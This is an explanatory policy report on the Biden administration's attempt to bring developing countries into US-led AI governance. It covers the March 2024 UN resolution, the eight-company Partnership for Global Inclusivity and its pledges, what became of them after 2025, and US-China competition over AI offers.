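# The Biden administration's approach to including the Global South in AI governance

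## The policy's aims and the March 2024 UN resolution

In 2024 the administration of US President Joe Biden tried to draw developing countries into a US-led international order for artificial intelligence (AI). It led the United Nations General Assembly's first stand-alone resolution on AI, adopted on 21 March, and in September it launched a partnership with eight US technology companies to widen access to the technology. The administration wanted developing countries to accept the common principles that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and that governments and companies should respect human rights when building and using them. It offered these countries help in acquiring and using AI, and a larger role in international discussions of how to govern it.

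The countries concerned are often called the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The main help offered was capacity building, which means providing training, computing power, data and institutions that leave a country better able to build, use and regulate AI itself. For a health ministry that buys a diagnostic program from abroad, capacity means having staff who can test the program on local patients and a regulator able to reject it.

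The UN resolution drew on the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023, which set requirements for federal agencies and developers of powerful systems. Section 11 of the order directed the United States to lead efforts towards a "strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and harnessing its benefits, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. The resolution's title takes the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the order. A senior official told reporters that the administration had tried to turn the order's definitions of trustworthiness and reliability into a document that other states could accept, according to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*.

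Some of the ideas were older than the order. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* traces them to voluntary commitments the White House obtained from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies in July 2023, and then to a G7 code of conduct and the declaration that 28 countries endorsed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Most developing countries therefore encountered the American principles only after US companies, the White House and the G7 had shaped them.

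The Biden administration pursued a UN resolution after critics objected that other AI agreements had left out developing nations, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024). In the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan attributed the choice of the UN to Biden's wish to restore American leadership there and to the need for "a truly global conversation".

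A General Assembly resolution is a limited means to such an aim, because the Assembly can recommend action to its 193 member states but cannot oblige them to pass laws, pay money or hand over technology. It can also set up new UN bodies and instruct UN staff. Diplomats value its texts largely as agreed language they can cite in later talks. In the joint statement *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, ARTICLE 19, Access Now and other civil society groups urged states to use the resolution this way in the negotiations then under way on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy.

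### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) has a preamble that gives reasons and 13 numbered paragraphs in which the Assembly resolves, requests or encourages. The opening verb of each paragraph sets its force. "Calls upon" introduces a request, "encourages" introduces a weaker one, and "acknowledges" does not introduce a request.

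The resolution's fullest statement on giving developing countries a say in the rules is in its preamble, which gives the reasons for the requests that follow. There the Assembly recognises that developing countries face "unique challenges" in keeping pace with AI. It stresses the urgency of capacity building and of technical and financial assistance, to close digital divides and to support these countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in international forums on AI governance.

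In paragraph 1, a single line, the Assembly resolves to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", but it sets no target, date or measure. Paragraph 2 ties AI to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and education. In the same paragraph, the Assembly stresses that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access. This wording is a safeguard for poorer states, whose governments could cite it if they feared expensive safety requirements written in richer countries.

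The Assembly makes its practical requests in paragraph 4, calling on member states and inviting companies and others to help developing countries in seven ways.

| Sub-paragraph | Assistance |
|---|---|
| 4(a) | Expand participation in digital transformation through AI capacity building, knowledge sharing, technology transfer and digital literacy |
| 4(b) | Improve connectivity and access to innovations through "stronger partnerships" |
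| 4(c) | Help countries, the least developed above all, to overcome structural obstacles, including through affordable technology and research |
| 4(d) | Aim to increase funding for research on AI and digital technology that serves the development goals, and build research capacity in all regions |
| 4(e) | Strengthen technical expertise, the use of data and compute (the chips and cloud services on which AI runs), national regulation and public procurement |
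| 4(f) | Urgently mobilise technology transfer, capacity building, technical assistance and financing, in line with each country's own needs and priorities |
| 4(g) | Promote access to AI, and its design, development and use, for sustainable development |

The list covers more than the supply of finished products. A country could seek help with writing its own AI rules and buying systems competently under 4(e), and with designing systems under 4(g). The list is weakest on technology transfer, which 4(a) and 4(f) both make subject to "mutually agreed terms". This means that the holder of the technology must consent to the transfer, its price and its conditions. The resolution gives no country the right to demand a model, a chip design or a patent licence, and it commits no government to making its companies supply one. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, confirmed this when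 she introduced the draft. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), she stated that the United States understood the words to mean "a voluntary basis".

The resolution on AI capacity building that China led in July 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, attaches the same phrase to technology transfer, so the reservation was not peculiar to the United States. But it has a strong effect in AI, because private companies own most of the leading systems. Under the resolution, those companies and the governments that license their exports decide how much technology to transfer.

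Paragraph 5 contains what the administration most wanted in return. It calls upon all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Sullivan and Vice President Kamala Harris singled out the protection of human rights in their statements on the day the resolution passed. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories strongly commended the passage and called such language "an uphill battle" at the UN. However, they found human rights too thinly connected to the development goals elsewhere in the text. Roll Call saw no clear sign that the request would affect China's reported use of AI against its Uyghur minority.

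Paragraph 6 lists many measures for all countries, a few of which directly concern poorer ones. The Assembly encourages states to promote AI that preserves linguistic diversity, with attention to the languages in training data. It also encourages them to support workers whom AI may displace, especially in the least developed countries. It allows states to take these measures within "their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", which made the list easier for governments with very different laws to accept.

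In paragraph 8, the Assembly "acknowledges the need" for more inclusive participation in governing AI, particularly by communities from developing countries. In paragraph 13, it acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to global consensus, including by helping developing countries take part in deliberations. Neither paragraph gives developing countries a seat, a vote or a share of places in any forum. The resolution uses "calls upon" for assistance with the technology but "acknowledges" for participation in governing it, a difference that bears on the later argument over access and voice.

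### What the text leaves out

The preamble limits the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". FedScoop reports that an official called this a "purposeful choice" to help reach consensus. The administration addressed military AI separately and was collecting endorsements for its own non-binding declaration on the subject. ARTICLE 19 and the other groups objected that the Assembly had set no standard for distinguishing military systems from civilian ones, although many systems can serve both purposes.

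The resolution provides no new money either. States should aim to increase research funding and mobilise financing, but the text gives no sum, donor or deadline, and in paragraph 10 the Assembly asks UN agencies to help "within their respective mandates and resources". The civil society groups complained that the passages on closing the digital divide relied on "stronger partnerships" when funding commitments were urgent. Munoz Tellez (2024) made a similar criticism in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation of developing countries. She found important principles in the text but no way forward on digital divides, capacity or financing, and thought it dealt inadequately with the unfair exploitation of data. She also complained that it fails to highlight open-source AI, which is largely fair, since paragraph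 6 mentions open-source systems once, as an example.

Washington had already announced the spending it could point to. The U.S. State Department's *United Nations General Assembly Adopts by Consensus U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) lists a September 2023 plan to work with Congress on providing $15 million in assistance for the responsible use and governance of AI, among other objectives. It also lists $21 million from US companies for AI projects that serve the development goals and for training 4 million people in AI skills. These amounts are small compared with the needs that paragraph 4 describes, and they did not depend on the resolution.

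The resolution also creates no institution and no binding duties. The Assembly's limited powers explain the lack of binding duties, but it could have set up a panel, a fund or a forum. Instead, it settled for "continuing the discussion" in paragraph 8.

### How the United States won consensus

American officials spent more than 40 hours in sessions with other delegations, Data Center Knowledge reports. The talks lasted three months according to press accounts, and "nearly four months" according to Sullivan's statement. Officials told FedScoop and other outlets that they had considered thousands of edits and heard from 120 countries. Asked about resistance from Russia and China, they described "lots of heated conversations" and said they had actively engaged both countries, along with Cuba, according to Alper (2024), in *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*. One official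 said the final text generally included most of the edits those three countries had suggested. The press accounts give no examples, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what the three obtained, or how much of paragraph 4 came from developing countries.

Sponsorship is a better measure of support because sponsors publicly put their names to a text. The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, including the United States, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. Three days later, the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, put the number at more than 60, and India had joined. Officials counted 97 on 20 March. By the time the Assembly adopted the text the next day, the official record listed 123 sponsors, including China, Indonesia, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Russia and Cuba did not sponsor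 the resolution, but neither blocked it.

The breadth of that list is evidence that developing countries found the text acceptable. The consensus is weaker evidence, because a resolution passes by consensus when no member asks for a vote, so a state with reservations can keep quiet. Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution*, reported for the Associated Press that the text had the support of all 193 members, and Thomas-Greenfield claimed that all of them had "spoken in one voice". Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position after the adoption, but the Assembly's president refused her the floor because he had closed the item. She insisted for the record that Mexico had asked in time. Thomas-Greenfield was the only national representative to speak on the draft before the Assembly adopted it, though ambassadors from the Bahamas, Morocco, Singapore, Japan, the Netherlands and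 the United Kingdom appeared with her at a news conference afterwards.

ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories also criticized the United States for taking the text straight to the plenary, outside the Assembly's usual committees, and asked that future versions avoid this "solo approach".

### Norms or principles

Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the draft resolution "cements a global consensus" on what safe AI is and what it is for. In the White House's *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024), Harris called the resolution a historic step towards "clear international norms". She argued that past technological revolutions had too often spread their benefits unfairly, and that there was now a path by which "all nations gain access to AI resources and expertise". Sullivan was more restrained and spoke of "a baseline set of principles" to guide the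 next steps.

Sullivan's description fits the text best. The *American Journal of International Law* note finds goals and principles in the resolution but no rules, no process for drafting a binding agreement and no proposed form of international AI governance. It credits the resolution with broader support than its predecessors and with linking AI more thoroughly to sustainable development. Harris's path to access appears in paragraph 4 as a request, which each government and company may answer as it sees fit.

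Within weeks, the administration was arguing for a narrow reading of the resolution. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported on a confidential paper that US diplomats had circulated to other governments. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had proposed a scientific panel on AI, a partnership for capacity building and technology sharing in developing countries, and a global fund with an initial $10 billion. In the paper, the US called any new panels, funds or partnerships "premature". It warned that the March resolution "should not be misconstrued" as a call for new UN agencies, and denied that the text placed the UN at the centre of multilateral work on AI. It argued that existing agencies could do the work without duplication, and that the Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, could take up AI for food security. It also argued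 that companies, scientists and civil society needed a place in decisions, which a UN-centred system might not give them. Five months later, the State Department launched its own partnership, with American technology companies as members.

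## The partnership with eight technology companies

Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in New York on 23 September 2024, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. Its members were the State Department, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to the State Department's launch fact sheet, *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), the members together committed more than $100 million to expand the use of AI in developing countries. The commitments followed the March resolution, which had invited companies to help these countries acquire the technology.

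### Blinken's case for working with companies

In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* (2024), the transcript of the launch, Blinken said AI is "inclusive" when more people can use, understand and develop it to solve the problems they face. He said it should also draw on and help preserve cultural and linguistic diversity, and reduce inequities within and between countries. He added that civil society, companies, governments and international organisations should all "have a voice" in how the world governs AI.

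He argued that making AI inclusive served the US national interest and the interests of American firms, entrepreneurs and investors, and was "not an act of generosity". Diseases, rising temperatures and the migration that follows hunger all cross borders, so Americans gain when people elsewhere can use AI to address these problems. He also expected wider access to produce better inventions. No country has a monopoly on good ideas, he said, and many of AI's greatest advances come from people adapting it to their own needs.

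Blinken called partnerships with companies "part of the secret sauce of success" but did not argue the point at length. One reason for such partnerships is that a government cannot offer access to privately owned systems without the owners' agreement.

The Partnership had three aims:

- **Compute** meant access to advanced models, open-source tools and credits for cloud services, so that developers in poorer countries could build and adapt their own applications.
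- **Capacity** meant training people to use and adapt AI. Blinken said that the transfer of knowledge was among the requests he heard most often abroad.
- **Context** meant creating local datasets with governments, businesses and communities, including data on indigenous languages and cultures.

David Zapolsky of Amazon cited Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, as an example of what such access can do. It runs a free text-message service on which an AI help desk answers mothers' questions and starts a referral if it detects a risk. Zapolsky said the service reached 1.5 million mothers. A service like this needs computing power, staff who can run it and data in the languages its users write. But none of the partnership's three aims covers the voice in governance that Blinken had included in his definition, and no developing-country government was a member.

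### What each member pledged

Some of the pledges were offers that the State Department expressly linked to the Partnership, others were programmes the companies already ran, and Microsoft's was largely business investment. The credits in the table let the holder use a cloud service or a model for free, up to a stated value.

| Member | Pledge | How the fact sheet presents it |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million in foreign aid to widen access, including compute credits | Part of the Partnership, if funds are available |
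| State Department | $23 million for AI governance, human rights, exchanges and other programmes | Announced alongside the Partnership, subject to work with Congress |
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits | Part of the Partnership |
| Amazon | Free AI training for 2 million more people by 2025 | Existing commitment |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models for government projects | Part of the Partnership |
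| Google | $10 million for the aims of its memorandum with the State Department | Part of the Partnership |
| Google | $120 million fund for AI training, and $275 million from its charitable arm for AI projects and research | Worldwide company programmes |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028, and AI training for 2 million people by 2026 | Existing programmes |
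| Meta | More than $10 million in 2024 and 2025 for open-source AI, through grants, training and advertising credits | Worldwide company programme with no stated link |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 for data centres, connectivity and training | A contribution to the Partnership, but largely commercial investment |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | Part of the Partnership |
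| Nvidia | More than $60 million in free cloud credits for start-ups in 2024 | Existing programme |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits through a new OpenAI Academy | New company programme with no stated link |

The government money was less certain than Blinken's speech suggested. He said that the State Department and USAID, the main US aid agency, "will spend $33 million", but in the fact sheet the department only "intends" to provide $10 million and "plans" to provide the other $23 million. Over half of the $23 million was for programmes that use AI to advance democracy, human and labour rights, and justice. About $5 million was for academic and professional exchanges, over $3 million for detecting disinformation and preventing violence against religious minorities, and $1.3 million for USAID's work on responsible AI. Blinken had called governance the foundation of inclusive AI,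 but the clearest help for governments writing their own AI policies was a $1.2 million project for members of the Organization of American States.

The companies' own accounts do not always match the fact sheet. Nvidia's announcement, Berry's *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*, promises about $10 million in training without describing it as a yearly sum, but Nvidia's representative said "$10 million a year" on stage. Berry also names Apple as a member, though the State Department did not. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised more than $500 million in free technology and computing for over 30,000 non-profit organisations. The fact sheet omits this pledge, which would have been among the most useful to poorer countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the OpenAI Academy as part of the company's commitment to the Partnership, but the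 fact sheet does not mention that link.

### How the pledges add up

It is not clear how the State Department reached "more than $100 million". The sums that the fact sheet expressly links to the Partnership, leaving out Microsoft's investment, total $41 million: $10 million each from the State Department, Amazon, Google and Nvidia (for one year of training), and $1 million from Anthropic. Meta's and OpenAI's pledges raise the total to $52 million, and the State Department's other $23 million raises it to $75 million.

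A broad count, which includes every dollar figure in the table, comes to nearly $12.6 billion. Microsoft's $12 billion makes up more than 95% of this. The remaining $565 million consists of $395 million for Google's programmes (including its $10 million for the Partnership), $70 million from Nvidia, $45 million from IBM, $33 million from the State Department, $10 million each from Amazon and Meta, and $1 million each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

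The official figure lies between the two counts, and several combinations of pledges would produce it. Adding IBM's $45 million to the $75 million, for example, gives $120 million. The fact sheet does not identify the pledges the department counted, the countries that would benefit or the members' deadline for delivery. The figure also combines cash with credits. Companies value the credits at prices they set themselves, and probably spend less than that to provide them.

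### The Research Agenda and the Playbook

Blinken released two government documents on the same day. The Global AI Research Agenda was meant to encourage AI research with international partners and set out principles, priorities and practices for it. The AI in Global Development Playbook identified actions that the United States and its development partners could take to use AI for sustainable development. The fact sheet listed no separate budget for either document.

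### Delivery after January 2025

To find projects, the U.S. Department of State issued a flyer inviting expressions of interest through its website by 31 January 2025. The flyer's wording, that the members had "announced plans to provide" more than $100 million, was more cautious than in September. The call reached at least one middle-income country, Turkey, where the higher education council, YÖK (2025), publicised it on 17 January and mentioned $10 million in State Department funding.

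*Apply Now* (Vota, 2025), a notice for people working on technology and development, described a smaller offer. Vota wrote that each project needed at least one leader affiliated with a government, and that the help consisted of Claude subscriptions or credits for using Claude directly or through Amazon's cloud. He thought the call "probably" drew on Anthropic's pledge of up to $1 million. If he was right, the Partnership's first known call offered about 1% of the headline sum. The two notices may also describe different parts of the same programme.

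President Donald Trump took office on 20 January, 11 days before the deadline, and ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid the same day. According to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a tracker from a US health policy organisation, a later order froze all payments, even for work already under way. The administration then dissolved USAID and cancelled most foreign aid awards, including 86% of USAID's by KFF's count. The Partnership's $10 million was foreign aid, so it fell under the review, which began before the State Department had finished collecting applications. The companies did not need aid money to hand out their own credits, but applicants had applied through the department.

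A year later, the AI governance researcher Chinasa Okolo reported in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (2026) that the closure of USAID had left many, if not all, of its digital programmes without funding. She described the Research Agenda as non-operational. She also found that prospects were uncertain for USAID's responsible AI programme and for work on disinformation, human rights, cultural exchange and policy frameworks, the main purposes of the $23 million. AI Connect, an older State Department programme run with the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, had held no events since November 2024.

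Okolo wrote that the Partnership's status was "unclear", and later in the same article called it "inoperational". "Unclear" is the safer description, since an idle programme can look the same from outside as one that officials have formally ended. The copy of the fact sheet on Granted AI, a grants listing site, carries a State Department banner marking it as archived, but the banner covers material released throughout Biden's term, so it is not evidence that the Partnership was closed.

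Web searches turn up no named project that received credits or money through the Partnership. Some may exist, since a grant might appear only in federal spending records and a company can credit a customer's account without announcing it. Some US aid for AI continued under new aims. In a 2026 call for proposals, *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption*, the U.S. Department of State offered $4 million from the 2024 aid budget to prepare countries to buy American AI.

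The change of president was less of a risk to the companies' own programmes. OpenAI planned to run its Academy with its own credits and staff, and Google planned to deliver training in local languages through non-profit organisations. Neither plan depended on the $33 million from the US government.

### Microsoft's data centre in Kenya

The company investment that Washington promoted most visibly in Africa was a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. President William Ruto announced it on a state visit to Washington in May 2024, four months before the Partnership's launch, and the fact sheet does not name it. It is therefore only an indirect test of the Partnership, though it is the kind of project that Microsoft's $12 billion was supposed to pay for.

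G42 and local partners were to build the centre at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, and run it on geothermal power. According to Communications Africa, it would give East Africa its own region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, within 24 months of the final agreements. By September 2025 the developers had not broken ground. Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) describes the project as unlikely to go ahead.

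Explanations for the delay differ. Ruto blamed electricity, saying the centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of around 3,000 megawatts. Semafor pointed out that he was using the example to justify a $38 billion infrastructure programme ahead of an election. Officials told Semafor that Kenya's Treasury had not approved the necessary funding. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that talks broke down because Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft asked.

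The last two accounts are consistent, since such a guarantee would commit public money for years. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that the companies wanted a guarantee because Kenya's business market was too small to justify $1 billion on its own and lenders increasingly insist on guaranteed revenue in riskier countries. Power was also a constraint. At the Partnership's launch, Smith had compared the spread of AI to that of electricity and noted that 43% of Africans still had no electricity.

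John Tanui, a senior official at Kenya's information ministry, insisted that the project was "not failed or withdrawn", according to TechCentral, and the companies may build a smaller centre. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. A month later, Microsoft confirmed plans to close part of the engineering hub it had opened in Nairobi in 2019, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The company said it remained committed to the country and would keep staff there.

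### Whose markets the pledges served

Critics object that such pledges mainly help the companies win customers. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western corporations use their technological lead to dominate markets in developing countries, often at the expense of local innovation. Interviewed in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Okolo cautions against corporate partnerships and recommends that developing countries learn more from one another.

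The form of the pledges partly supports this objection. Amazon's credits are for Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic's are for Claude. When the free credits run out, a health ministry that has built a service on them must start paying for it or pay to move to another supplier. Meta's help favours developers who use its Llama models, though these tie users less closely to Meta because they can run on other companies' machines. Local-language datasets could help a country's own researchers, but they could also improve products that foreign companies sell there.

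Blinken responded by embracing the shared interest, which is a reasonable answer. A company that expects future customers has more reason to stay than a donor with nothing to gain. Events in 2025 partly support him, since the public funding became uncertain within four months of the launch while the companies still had commercial reasons to continue. Okolo accepts that company programmes may align with national interests, but warns that companies could withdraw because of changes in strategy, trade tensions, regulation or expected profits.

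Events in Kenya support her warning. Microsoft wanted customers in East Africa but would not build there without guaranteed revenue. In April 2026 it announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, where private demand is stronger. Shared interest is therefore more likely to keep companies in larger, richer developing countries than in those with the least computing power.

Okolo prefers deals like the one in December 2024, when the US government's development finance agency invested $90 million in Cassava Technologies, an African company, alongside Google and the Finnish investor Finnfund. Cassava uses Nvidia's technology, so American suppliers still gain, but an African company owns the infrastructure.

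## American AI as an alternative to Chinese offers

The Cassava investment put American public money into African networks and data centres, a market where Chinese companies had been building for years. The Biden administration saw this competition as a further reason to help developing countries with AI. Officials argued that if American companies did not supply the technology, Chinese ones would, and the buyers would be less safe.

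### What China was offering

China's oldest offer was physical infrastructure. Chinese companies have built fibre-optic cables, mobile networks, data centres and city surveillance systems abroad since 2015 under the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of the Belt and Road programme. In a typical project, a Chinese state bank lends the money, a company such as Huawei supplies the equipment, and the host government repays the loan over many years. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021, built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. Then-President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there from foreign servers, citing digital sovereignty.

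Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese offers. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China helps its partners close the infrastructure gap and sells them affordable equipment and technology (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*). She was answering a charge that China was "pulling up the ladder" behind it as it developed, so Beijing also has to defend its motives.

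President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in October 2023, 12 days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. The initiative is a short statement of principles without a budget. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others' development. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a note from a European standards office in China, also highlights the principles of respecting national sovereignty and developing AI as a global public good under the UN.

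In 2024 China took these ideas to the General Assembly, which adopted China's resolution on AI capacity building on 1 July. China also set up a "group of friends" at the UN to promote capacity building and published an action plan, according to the China News Service report *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Li and Xie, 2026).

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, argued for the resolution on the grounds of inequality. He said in China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it. He wanted countries to be able to use the technology and also develop it as equals. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun went further in Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), saying that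 every country has a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development and to a path that suits its own conditions. On this view, the world cannot govern AI fairly until most countries have the means to build it.

Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

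The weak point in China's case is its idea of sovereignty, which protects governments from outside pressure but does little for their citizens. A government that used imported cameras to track its opponents could cite sovereignty to reject outside criticism.

### The March and July resolutions compared

The two UN resolutions are similar despite the rivalry between their sponsors. In the July text, the UN General Assembly reaffirms the March resolution by name. Both texts use the standard of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and leave out military uses.

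| Subject | March resolution, led by the United States | July resolution, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 123 | More than 140 |
| Human rights | Calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law or poses undue risks to human rights | Emphasises the duty to respect human rights, but does not ask states to stop any use of AI |
| Capacity building | "Calls upon" states to help in seven ways, including with compute and regulation | "Encourages" states to share knowledge, train people and set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres |
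| Business conditions | Seeks a "non-discriminatory business environment" (paragraph 9) | Seeks the same (paragraph 6) |
| Role of the UN | Acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to consensus | Supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation |

The March and July texts differ most clearly on human rights. The July text mentions them several times, and in paragraph 2 the Assembly encourages states to respect them fully when they write AI into national development plans. But it contains no request like the one in March to stop using certain systems. In paragraph 3 the Assembly also places human rights after international law and the UN Charter, which protects states from interference. The March request still stands because the July text reaffirms the March text.

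The China-led text's capacity-building provisions have more detail about training and research but are not plainly stronger. Its main list of assistance begins with the weaker verb "encourages". It provides no new money and does not mention computing power, the resource that developing countries find hardest to buy. It does ask the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles these countries face and make recommendations, which gave them a fixed occasion to return to the subject.

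Both texts use the same phrase about business conditions, which Fu used to criticize the United States. Ten days before the vote, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu called the rule a sanction that would divide the world's AI standards, and said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution does not mention investment rules or export controls, but in its preamble the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. China could cite that line against American restrictions.

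The United States nevertheless co-sponsored the July resolution. Its UN mission said the text furthered the approach of the March resolution, and the vocabulary the two texts share supports that claim. Fu called them complementary, describing the American one as "more general", and thanked the United States for its positive role. China had also co-sponsored the American resolution in March, joining at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). Bloomberg judged the July text "largely symbolic" and thought it mattered mainly as part of the competition to write the rules for AI.

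Co-sponsorship committed each government to little, since neither text is binding. The outcome was convenient for developing countries, most of which could support both powers' resolutions without having to choose between them.

### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan made the case against Chinese technology most openly on 24 October 2024, at the National Defense University in Washington. He was presenting Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI to military and intelligence officers, and most of the speech concerned their work. Near the end, he said developing economies wanted to know how to use AI and did not want to be left behind.

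He warned that China was building "its own technological ecosystem" with digital infrastructure that would not protect sensitive data. It could also enable mass surveillance and censorship, spread misinformation and make countries "vulnerable to coercion". He said the United States therefore had to "compete to provide a more attractive path", ideally before countries were so committed to China that turning back would be expensive. He promised wide access to computing power just below the most advanced level, which could still transform health, agriculture and manufacturing. He also previewed a policy on where the most advanced chips could go, which became the diffusion rule of January 2025.

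Sullivan gave no examples of the harms he described, but there is some evidence for the warning about data. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied the report. Chinese law also requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A government that lets a Chinese company run its data centre therefore depends on that company being willing and able to refuse an order from Beijing.

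American suppliers carry such risks too. US law can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, though companies can contest such demands publicly and American courts can review them. The US government can also withhold the technology. In a July 2026 article for Brookings, a US think tank, Cameron Kerry argued that an embargo by the Trump administration on Anthropic's latest models "scorches its hopes to export American AI". A health ministry in Africa could reasonably worry about coercion from either the American or the Chinese government.

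Sullivan's point about timing is stronger because it does not depend on China's intentions. As with the companies' free credits, switching suppliers later is costly, so early sales tend to lead to more. A cautious buyer might therefore want more than one supplier.

### Digital solidarity and Cassava

Blinken had not named China when he launched the Partnership a month earlier. He justified the programme by what people could do with AI and what Americans would gain. The two speeches are compatible, since American interests included competing with China, but they had different audiences. Developing countries generally resist being asked to take sides, so an appeal against China would probably have been less welcome at the UN than at a military college.

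The State Department had tried to join the two arguments in its international cyberspace and digital strategy of May 2024, under the name "digital solidarity". The term meant a willingness to work with partners on shared goals, help them build capacity and support one another, for example after a cyberattack. The department contrasted this with seeking digital sovereignty by restricting data flows and foreign suppliers. It argued that countries would be safer and richer if they relied on trusted partners than if each tried to control its own technology.

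China promised almost the opposite, since Guo's statement centres on respect for digital sovereignty. This wording clearly appeals to former colonies that have long bought their technology from abroad, but it is hard to reconcile with a data centre that depends on Chinese loans, equipment and maintenance. The United States was more candid about dependence in its wording, but it asked poorer countries to trust much stronger partners.

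The investment in Cassava was a concrete example of solidarity. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, owns fibre networks and data centres in several African countries, so it works in the same part of the market as the Digital Silk Road. The US development finance agency bought a $90 million equity stake in the company. As a shareholder, it shares the losses if the business fails, whereas a government that has borrowed from a Chinese bank must repay the loan even if few customers come. The sum was modest, at less than a tenth of what Microsoft and G42 planned to spend on their one project in Kenya.

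### What developing countries chose

Developing countries mostly took what was useful from both sides. Many users chose cheap Chinese models once good ones became available. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office. R1 came close to the leading American reasoning models on many tests at a fraction of their price, and anyone could download it for free. In a January 2026 report on AI adoption, Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has a reason to stress Chinese gains, but its estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's lower price.

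Downloadable models also weaken part of Sullivan's warning. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers sends no data to China, and the Chinese government cannot switch the model off. But DeepSeek's own app stores users' data in China, and a downloaded copy can carry the political censorship that DeepSeek trained into it. A buyer with little money may still be more willing to accept those risks than to pay for an American subscription.

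Malaysia has said that it wants to work with both the United States and China, and it has good economic reasons to. It ranks fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware, according to IMF figures cited in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026), and American cloud companies have invested heavily there. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would use Huawei's AI chips on a national scale, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The episode suggests that a country dependent on American chips is less free to work with both powers than its leaders would like.

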